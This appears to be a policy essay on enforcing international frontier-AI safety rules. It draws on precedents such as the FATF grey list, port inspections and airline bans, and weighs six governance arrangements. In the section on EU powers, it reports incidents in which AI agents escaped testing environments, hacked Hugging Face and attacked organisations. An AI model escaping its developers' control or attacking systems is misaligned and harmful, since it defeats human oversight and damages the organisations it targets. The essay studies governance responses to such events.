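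Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks enforce the FATF's list by moving money out of listed countries. She estimated a fall of about 15 per cent in bank inflows, but from a sample with only ten listed countries. A larger sample, with 47 listed countries and 88 others, gives a fall of about 2 per cent, which could be due to chance. Banks also consult many other lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers, so some may learn little from the FATF's list.

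A developing country that depends on foreign banks probably loses money when the FATF lists it, but the loss is more likely to be near Lagarda and Verastegui's figure than the often-quoted 7.6 per cent.

### Why governments respond

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. The political scientist Julia Morse, who wrote a book about the list, said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009 and more than 100 had them six years later. The FATF started the current form of its list in 2010. Five years after being listed, almost every country had such a law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over a similar period. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

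Banks pay attention to the list because their own regulators fine them for failing to check customers. Morse put such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Payments to a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop serving it. Local banks then lobby their government for stricter rules, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, grey-listing had little effect at first. But foreign bank lending fell sharply when the FATF threatened to move the country to a worse category, and companies that handle money from Filipinos abroad became important supporters of reform.

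But Morse's comparison does not isolate the effect of fear. The countries the FATF listed started with the weakest laws, so they had the most to change. Their action plans could also require the same laws she counted. Some countries would have responded to the review and the technical help without any threat from banks.

Governments may also overestimate the threat. If ministers believe that listing will drive investors away, they will pass laws to avoid it, even if the investors would have stayed. An AI body could benefit from a similar belief for a while, but relying on it would be risky, because the belief could end quickly if a few countries ignored the list without losing any business.

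### Objections to the grey list

Listing can hurt people who have nothing to do with money laundering. According to Morse, some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, which can charge more. Other banking rules also contributed to this. The FATF's standards do not call for banks to cut off whole classes of customers, and the FATF asks governments to protect humanitarian aid and money that migrants send home. But it cannot make banks keep unprofitable customers abroad.

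The burden falls mainly on poorer countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted 12 African countries on the list after Bolivia returned to it in June 2025, and only three places in the richer "Global North". Eight of those 12 had left by the end of October 2026. This weakens the claim that poor countries cannot complete their action plans, but it does not show that the plans were the best use of their money.

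Another objection is that governments pass laws and then neglect them, as the FATF's own ratings suggest. The current action plans try to prevent this by requiring results, so Kenya and Nepal, for instance, must both show an increase in money laundering investigations and prosecutions. That is better than requiring another law, but police can also increase their case counts by pursuing small offenders. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that their study measures how banks and investors responded, not whether money laundering declined.

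The choice of which countries to list is also political. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never one of the largest economies. Morse notes that American laws on trusts and property have helped people hide money in the United States. Because the FATF lists countries by consensus, a powerful member has a good chance of protecting itself or an ally.

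The FATF has responded to some of this. In October 2024 it changed its criteria to give priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and others with a large financial sector. It now reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and can give them two years to improve before it decides whether to list them. In June 2026 it added an exemption for humanitarian aid to its standard on terrorism sanctions and admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of regulators from 83 developing economies, as an observer (FATF, 2026).

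It is too early to say how well these changes work, because all four countries that the FATF listed in 2026 had their evaluations in 2024, before the new round began. The same members still decide which countries to list, so the changes address the burden on poor countries much better than the complaint that those decisions are political.

### Refusing entry to ships

Port authorities can put pressure on a company without going through its government. Every ship is registered in a "flag state", which should make sure that it meets global conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. Some flag states take the registration fees and check very little. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris memorandum to inspect foreign ships the same way. Authorities in Asia and the Pacific followed with the Tokyo memorandum in 1993.

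Neither group can inspect every ship, so both choose which ships to inspect by risk. Under the points system the Paris group introduced in 2011, a ship with five or more points counts as high-risk. A bulk carrier gets two points for its type, one if it is more than 12 years old, and two if its flag state has a very bad record. It gets more if the ship or its operating company has a poor record. Inspectors aim to board a high-risk ship about every six months, while a low-risk one may go two or three years without an inspection.

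An inspector who finds a minor fault can order the crew to fix it before the next port. If the fault makes the ship dangerous, the port authority detains the ship until the owner repairs it. The owner pays for the inspection and loses income every day the ship is detained. In 2023 the Paris group's authorities carried out about 17,000 inspections and the Tokyo group's about 30,000, and roughly 4 per cent in each region led to detention.

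The groups treat repeat offenders differently. Under EU law and the Paris memorandum, authorities ban a ship from all the region's ports if it has been detained several times and sails under a poorly performing flag. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least a year, and further offences can lead to a permanent ban. The Tokyo group has no common ban, but it publishes a list of ships detained at least three times in a year, and its members inspect those ships more often. Individual countries such as Australia can also ban a ship under their own laws.

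This pressure also affects flag states. An owner whose ships keep losing time to inspections has a reason to register them under a flag with a better record, and the old flag state then loses the fees. The regional group keeps the shared records and the list of flags, but the national authorities that control ports impose the sanction.

A port ban works best on ships that need the region's trade, because other ships can avoid the region. For example, many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil despite Western sanctions rarely enter European ports, so European inspectors have little power over them.

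### Banning airlines and rating their regulators

The EU can also keep foreign airlines out. The European Commission consults safety experts from the member states and hears from the airline or its government before adding the airline to a list that binds the whole EU. If a country's aviation authority is too weak, the Commission can ban all the airlines that authority oversees. After the June 2025 update, the list had 169 airlines, including 142 from 17 countries with inadequate oversight.

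In that update the Commission banned all Tanzanian airlines. Tanzania's membership of CASSOA, the East African safety agency, did not prevent this, because CASSOA can only give advice.

In the American system, the FAA checks whether a country's aviation authority meets ICAO's standards, and puts the country in Category 1 if it does and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

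Downgrading a country's aviation regulator is milder than a European ban, but it can punish an airline for its regulator's faults. It can also affect a whole region, as the downgrade of the shared Eastern Caribbean authority did. The European Commission can instead ban a single airline. An AI regulator should probably be able both to downgrade a national regulator and to ban a single developer, since a bad developer can operate under a good regulator.

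Restrictions like these can outlast the original problem. Thailand did not regain the top American rating until April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO withdrew its safety warning.

### The European Union's powers over AI models

The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office does most of the enforcement.

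The AI Office would normally start by asking a developer for documents. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer binding commitments instead, and can challenge any fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

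The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. A company might accept even a fine that large to stay ahead of its competitors, but an order to withdraw a model from the EU would be harder to ignore.

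The Commission's first cases concern last summer's escapes, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily sent documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, as saying the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

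On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

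The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies at all, a question that *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised in October. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the act's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

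The Commission's case would be strongest if the model was already on sale in the EU, or if the same weak procedures also applied to models that were. It would be much weaker for a model that nobody in Europe could yet use. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU could use its powers only once a model was released, although a model can escape from a laboratory well before then. A narrow reading would let the EU regulate experiments in California, which the US government would almost certainly resist. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

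Developers can also respond by keeping their products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing unclear regulation. When this happens, European companies and hospitals have to manage without the product, so the Commission has to consider how much EU citizens would lose from a ban.

### What could take the place of bank access or port entry

An AI standard-setter without legal powers would need something to fill the banks' role. There are four main candidates, and a handful of countries and companies control most of them.

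| Lever | Who controls it | Whom it affects most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, with suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Countries and companies that want to build data centres | Does not stop models that already run |
| Cloud services | Mostly a few American and Chinese companies, and their governments | Smaller developers and countries without large data centres | The biggest developers own or can secure other computers |
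| Access to models | The developers and their governments | Countries that import AI | Users can switch to open models |
| Access to markets | The EU and other large groups of buyers | Developers that sell abroad | Buyers lose the product too |

Chips are the closest equivalent to bank access, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. But these controls work slowly, because a company that already has a data centre can keep using it for years. Chips are also much easier to smuggle than a tanker is to hide.

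If a firm in a country with no safeguards runs a dangerous model on rented computers, the cloud company can close its account within hours. But cloud companies don't face fines like those that make banks follow the FATF's list. No law penalises Amazon or Alibaba for serving customers in a country that has failed an AI review, because no such review exists. Without such penalties, a list of non-compliant countries might change very little.

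Developers can also refuse to serve a country, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with China. Using this to punish weak regulation would often be a mistake. If a ministry failed to report an incident, the country's hospitals might lose the models they use and would probably turn to an open model with fewer safeguards. Fear of the penalty would also give governments a reason to hide incidents. Restricting particular uses, such as automated hacking, would do less damage.

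The first three levers have the same political problem. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can withhold chips, cloud services or models from Kenya or Indonesia, but those countries cannot do the same in return. The FATF's list also affects developing economies most, even though large financial centres handle much of the world's dirty money. An AI list would be more unequal, because the most dangerous models would be built in the countries best able to punish others.

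It still makes sense to put some pressure on importing countries, because one that let companies run models without safeguards, or helped them resell restricted chips, would endanger others. But threatening such a country would do nothing about a developer in California or Hangzhou that skipped a safety test. The United States and China could restrain each other's developers to some extent, since the United States controls chips that China wants and China dominates the refining of several minerals that chipmakers need. However, both already restrict these supplies for commercial and military purposes, so each would suspect that a safety penalty was really a trade measure.

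Market access is the only one of the four levers that importing countries could use against developers, and they would need to act together to use it. The EU can do this because it applies one law across a very large market. Some proposals would go further and make trade in AI and chips depend on an international finding that a state regulates its developers properly.

Other regions could start with government purchasing. If the members of ASEAN or the African Union agreed to buy AI for hospitals, schools and power grids only from developers that had passed common tests, a developer that refused the tests would lose many customers at once. This would not require a treaty or a regional court, and governments could join late without delaying the others. But members would have to resist special offers, because a developer that wanted to break the agreement could offer one government free access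 to its AI or a new data centre.

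## Choosing an arrangement for frontier AI safety

Six arrangements for frontier AI safety have active supporters or a clear precedent in another field. Five questions help to compare them. Can the arrangement act within weeks? Can it protect the details of how developers build their models? Does it bind the states that host those developers? Does it reach other states? Would it survive if an important member left?

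### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states for meeting common safety rules, a system called jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would check, for example, that the United States had put the rules into law and could enforce them, but it would not license OpenAI or approve its models.

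Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that certified states could require. The first would cover models that take more than about 10²⁴ calculations to train, and the second would cover the companies that train them. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, whose operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The 10²⁴ threshold is out of date, since the Llama model that the testing institutes used in their 2024 pilot took about 38 times as many calculations to train. Trager and colleagues expected to revise the threshold, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities with less computing.

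Trade restrictions would give states a reason to get and keep the certificate. Certified states would stop selling advanced chips and models to uncertified states and would refuse their AI products, including goods made with the help of uncertified AI.

In the strictest version, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate, so punishment would follow automatically. Governments usually hope that others will punish an offender so they don't have to, but here a government would have to change its law to avoid taking part.

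The same rule makes the arrangement fragile. If the United States left, the other members' laws would require them to give up American models and chips, and many would rather repeal the laws. Trager and colleagues accept that other members could follow if a few key markets left, but reply that similar rules have worked in parts of shipping. However, no country dominates shipping as the United States dominates frontier AI.

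The import ban has also become harder to apply since 2023. So many companies now use AI to write software and design products that a ban on everything made using uncertified AI could cover much of world trade. A ban limited to AI services and chips would be easier to enforce and would still hurt a state with frontier developers.

The proposal's greatest strength is that it protects secrets. Each government would inspect its own companies, so no foreign inspector would need to see how OpenAI trains a model. The IAIO would still need technical knowledge to write good rules. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a rule without explaining the discovery behind it, though they admit this would be less persuasive.

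The IAIO proposal barely covers regional bodies, which could do at least two jobs. The IAIO would offer to monitor companies for states that cannot afford a regulator, but a regional body could do this instead and would know local languages and laws better. The IAIO could also certify a group of states that share one regulator, like the six Caribbean states with a joint aviation authority. Sharing a regulator would cost much less than building one in every state, but if it failed, every state in the group would be cut off.

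### A founding club that grows

The FATF's 16 founders wrote its first 40 recommendations in less than a year, but the FATF took much longer to reach the rest of the world. The Asia/Pacific Group was founded in 1997 and the Eurasian Group in 2004, 15 years after the FATF.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has designed a similar club for AI. Its *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* proposes that the G20's members set up a forum without a treaty. Any other state that hosts a large enough AI developer could join as a full member. The members would review one another's regulators, and SCSP expects companies and investors to avoid states that did badly in these reviews.

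Large developers would also vote. States together would hold twice as many votes as companies, and a state's share would grow with the number of large developers it hosted. Suppose the club had 20 states and 14 companies, eight of them American and six Chinese, and the companies split their votes equally. The American government and companies would together have about 36 per cent of the votes, and the Chinese government and companies about 27 per cent. The other 18 governments would share the remaining votes, about 37 per cent. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would be hard to defend in countries such as Kenya or Indonesia.

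Ho and colleagues warn that clubs can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Almost every country eventually accepted the FATF's standard, which partly answers this concern, but those countries feared losing access to foreign banks and had no rival standard to choose. A country that dislikes an AI club's rules could turn to the Shanghai organisation. SCSP wanted China in the forum partly to stop it from gathering other countries around different rules, which China has arguably now begun to do.

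Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group could deal with urgent risks first and leave matters that need lasting agreement to a larger group. On that reasoning, the founders could agree among themselves on emergency contacts and a first set of tests. They would do well to let regional bodies help draft the permanent standard, since countries that helped write it would have less reason to look for another.

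### OpenAI's plan for voluntary standards

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, sets out a looser arrangement. National AI safety institutes would help write technical standards. The United States would lead, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the process with national industry bodies. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI wants to build on: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Unlike the founding membership of the International Network, the list includes Germany and India but not the EU.

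The standards could cover three subjects. The first is how to measure the share of a company's AI research that AI systems do by themselves. OpenAI is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors. The second is which automated research should trigger an immediate human review. The third is how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity. According to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI wants to include incidents during testing as well as in real use.

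Each government would decide whether to put any of this into law. OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Of the six arrangements, this one could probably start soonest, because most of the institutes already work together and the US government would not give up any authority.

OpenAI compares its plan to aviation and financial regulation, where countries share standards but keep their national powers. States can refuse planes from a country that ignores aviation standards, and banks avoid countries on the FATF's grey list, but a developer could ignore OpenAI's standards without losing anything. When Sam Altman called for a forum of this kind in July, analysts at Brookings wrote that the G7 should accept the industry's help only if governments could enforce the result, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led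 international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

OpenAI can reply that it wants enforcement to come from national laws. Its blueprint for American legislation would require the US center to evaluate frontier models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the center having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

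Companies may also develop competing standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that the three developers hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight. It would write standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors. If its tests differed from the institutes' tests, developers would have a reason to prefer their own.

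OpenAI has since asked for more than measurement, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Voluntary standards would be a poor way to enforce such limits, because a developer that exceeded them would gain an advantage over those that complied.

### A UN institution with regional offices

António Guterres wants an arrangement open to every part of the world, and a UN agency with regional offices would be the most direct way to provide one. Every state could join, and the offices could train officials and collect incident reports. States that put capacity-building first would probably trust the agency more than a group of rich countries.

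Its supporters often cite the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1957, during the Cold War. Trager and colleagues argue that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they agreed on the agency's purpose. They have less in common on AI, however, and some might use inspections to learn about their rivals' companies.

The IAEA's system also has a gap that would be worse for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same limits would inspect Kenya but not the United States or China. If it found a violation by either of those two, it would have to refer the case to the Security Council, where both have a veto.

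A UN institution could still be useful without power over developers. It could maintain a list of emergency contacts in every country and keep the common record of incidents. Both tasks need almost universal membership. The US government would find them easier to accept than a global regulator, but it might still object to them.

### Regional regulators that recognise each other's tests

States could also agree to accept one another's test results without creating a new global body. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory tests a pesticide using the agreed methods, regulators in the other member countries must accept its data, though each still decides whether to allow the pesticide. Governments inspect their own laboratories and check one another's inspection programmes. India, South Africa and Singapore have joined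 the arrangement without being OECD members.

An AI safety test done in Singapore could be accepted in Brussels and Nairobi. The developer would then give fewer laboratories access, so fewer people would learn sensitive details. Trager and colleagues mention a similar system in electrical engineering, where the International Electrotechnical Commission organises peer reviews of testing bodies and does not let countries repeat tests.

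A ban on repeat tests would be a mistake for AI. Methods for testing chemicals change slowly, and a pesticide stays the same after the test. An AI model's results can depend on the tools and the number of attempts it gets, as the institutes' joint exercises found, and the developer may update the model a month later. Regulators should therefore accept a result only for the version tested and keep the right to repeat a sample of the tests.

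They would also need to know exactly what the other laboratory did. OpenAI has published a list of what testers should disclose, including the tools a model could use and the methods for bringing out its abilities. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn broad standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. Such criteria would make mutual recognition easier, but regulators should have the final say over them because OpenAI is one of the companies that assessors would judge.

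The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient laboratory. If all regions have to accept its results, one weak regulator can lower the standard for everyone. The OECD's checks on inspection programmes are a reasonable safeguard, but they depend on governments being able to agree on what counts as good work, which testers are still working out for AI agents.

### The United States and China first

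An agreement between the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, would cover the largest share of the risk with the fewest signatories. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) generally favour many overlapping bodies, but they make an exception for military AI, where they argue that no broader consensus is possible until these two countries agree.

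Curi reports that in September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Such notifications would give each government some practice in sharing bad news, though they would be much less than a safety standard.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to other governments, and the treaty took effect in 1970. But the drafts left the article on inspections blank, partly because the two countries could not by themselves settle the dispute over the role of Euratom, a regional body.

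Verification would be harder for AI than for uranium. SiliconANGLE notes that developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors in, so each would have to rely on intelligence, chip records and the other's assurances. A single accusation of cheating could end the agreement, and there would be no third member to keep it going.

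Other countries would also see the text only after it was finished. Supporters can fairly answer that a rule binding the main developers protects Kenya whether or not Kenya helped write it. But the two powers might not address the problems that matter most to importing countries, such as failures in local languages or developers withdrawing models without warning. Regions would have more influence if they agreed on a common position before the two powers finished negotiating.

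### One institution or many

Among these options, some people want one central institution and others prefer several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks for lessons in the history of other international agreements.

One argument for a central body is that it can be powerful enough to influence other agreements. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of a conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Without a central body, contradictory policies can last for decades. From 1987 the agreement that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost 30 years to agree on a correction. Attending many separate forums also costs more than attending one, which is hardest on poor countries and civil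 society groups.

The main argument against a central body is that large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a cut of 38 per cent. A central body can also be brittle, because lobbyists need to capture only one institution and its failure would affect everything it covers. If it survives but works badly, it can block better efforts.

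A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. The other countries accepted these weaker rules, but the United States later withdrew anyway.

Some effects of having several forums could be good or bad. A powerful state can take an issue to the forum that suits it best. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property out of a UN forum and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also got their treaty by leaving a forum that had stalled.

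Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they suggest monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps.

By these measures, the bodies working on frontier AI in late 2026 have a mixed record. They rarely contradict one another, mainly because so few have binding rules. The institutes coordinate their testing methods fairly well, and the current mix of bodies seems able to organise measurement on its own. The most important gap is that no international body can require a developer to stop, and there is little sign that the current mix will produce one that can.

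Kerry and colleagues are more optimistic about a network of many bodies. They argue that it can try several approaches at once, and that if one fails, the others can continue. This is a good argument for research, training and testing, where a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes. It is weaker for emergencies, because if ten offices receive the same warning, each may assume that another will act. One body should therefore be responsible for at least the alert system and the severity scale.

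### How the six compare

| Arrangement | Acts within weeks | Protects model details | Binds host states | Reaches other states | Survives an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | Only if national regulators act | Well, since each state inspects its own companies | Yes, if they join | Yes, through trade | Poorly if a large market leaves |
| Founding club | Possibly, while it is small | Better among allies than rivals | By peer pressure | Slowly, through regional bodies | Yes, unless a main host leaves |
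| Voluntary standards from national institutes | Yes for warnings, no for orders | Well, under existing agreements | No | Mostly through Kenya, India and Singapore | Yes, but not easily without the United States |
| UN institution | Unlikely | Poorly | Only with their consent | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Yes, within each market | Fairly well, with few laboratories | Only through market access | Only where regulators are competent | Yes |
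| United States and China first | Yes, while trust lasts | Hard between rivals | Yes | Not at first | No |

No arrangement does well on all five questions, and the hardest conflict to avoid is between binding host states and surviving a state's withdrawal. Certification and a deal between the two powers could both restrain the main developers, but both depend on those powers staying. The voluntary network and mutual recognition could survive a withdrawal because they require less of their members. It therefore makes sense to combine both kinds of arrangement, so that testing and warnings do not depend on the part most likely to collapse.

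### A model crosses a threshold

Suppose a Californian company sells a closed model that hospitals, banks and power companies use in ten Southeast Asian countries. Two months after the release, Singapore's institute tests it with new tools and finds that the model can shut down part of a simulated power grid without human help, which exceeds the agreed threshold.

If the United States were a certified state, Singapore would tell the American regulator and the IAIO. The American regulator would repeat the test, with much better access to the model than Singapore has. It could then order the company to restrict the model everywhere, perhaps within days. The IAIO or a regional body would tell the other nine countries. The process would stall if the American regulator disagreed with Singapore, because the IAIO has no power over the company and could only threaten to withdraw the whole country's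 certificate. The IAIO's members would hesitate for months before accepting the consequences of that.

Under OpenAI's plan, Singapore would rate the problem on the common scale and report it to the other institutes. Several could repeat the test at once, so this arrangement might confirm the result fastest. But the other nine countries have no institute in the group, so someone would have to tell them separately. Nobody in the group could order the company to act. It might well act anyway, to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but if it refused, the process would stall until the US government stepped in.

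The US government can quickly restrict foreign access to an AI model. SiliconANGLE reports that in June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the start of July. A similar order would stop foreigners from misusing the Californian model, but it could also take the model away from hospitals in ten countries without warning, and those countries would have no say in the decision.

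With mutual recognition, all ten countries would accept Singapore's result. Their regulators could then tell the company, without repeating the test, to switch off the model's hacking capabilities for local customers while hospitals kept access to the rest. This would give the region the most control. However, the regulators' orders would not apply outside the region, so someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a power grid in Vietnam. Even within the region, some of the ten countries might not act, either because they had no regulator with the power to do so or because they were waiting to see what their neighbours did.

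Under an agreement between the United States and China, the United States would check Singapore's result and tell China if it considered the danger serious enough. Together they could press developers in both countries to add protections. But both might prefer to keep the discovery quiet, because their armed forces are also interested in the ability to attack power grids. Neither would have to tell the nine other countries, which would depend on Singapore to inform them.

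In each version the full remedy has to come from the company or its home government. Regional bodies can still find problems, warn their members and limit local use. They can also prepare for a sudden withdrawal by making sure hospitals have another system to switch to. If the company had published the model's parameters, early warning would be the most valuable help a region could get.

### Building the regional level in stages

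A designer can build the regional level before the United States and China agree. It makes sense to start with the parts that are useful on their own and leave trade penalties until last.

The first stage is to give every country a contact for AI incidents. National cyber emergency teams already exchange warnings through regional groups such as AfricaCERT and ASEAN's regional team in Singapore. They could share warnings about AI incidents too, using a single severity scale that the International Network would maintain. Incidents are also politically the easiest place to begin, since OpenAI's plan and the US-China talks both deal with them. The organisers should send test messages at night and on holidays. The system is failing if many of these go unanswered for a day, or if members keep learning about incidents from the press.

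Next, the institutes that already have testers could start serving their neighbours. Singapore could do so for Southeast Asia, Kenya for East Africa and the EU's AI Office for Europe, including Norway and Iceland. Neighbours would lend staff and help write tests in their own languages. It would be a warning sign if the regional institutes mostly repeated what developers say about their own models because they could not get access to them before release. It would be another if neighbours stopped sending people, which would suggest that they see the work as a service to the host country.

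Once two institutes can get similar results from the same model, their governments can start to recognise each other's tests. Starting earlier would spread unreliable results. Each institute should publish how many models it has tested and how many crossed a threshold. If many developers choose one institute and it never finds a problem, the others should stop accepting its results until outsiders have checked its work.

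The next stage is to act on the test results. Governments in ASEAN, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic group could make common tests a condition of public contracts, and those with the legal power could restrict dangerous uses. They should agree beforehand on what happens to hospitals and power companies that depend on a model that fails the tests. This stage has failed if a model crosses a threshold and no government changes a contract or restricts a use, or if governments exempt most large purchases from the testing condition.

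Reviewing governments themselves would be worthwhile only after this, because reviewers would then have decisions to examine as well as laws. African states could build on their experience with the African Peer Review Mechanism. Elsewhere, officials could borrow the FATF network's methods, with reviewers from outside the region on every team. The reviews have become a formality if every country passes, or if ratings improve while governments still ignore test results.

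The last stage is certification with trade penalties. It needs a global standard-setter and is worth starting only if at least one of the two main host states takes part. The regional bodies would supply reviewers and monitor companies for their smaller members, while the global body would make the final decision on each certificate. The clearest sign of failure would be if the only uncertified states were those without frontier developers. If a host state later left, the trade penalties could end, but the emergency contacts and regional testers could continue without it.
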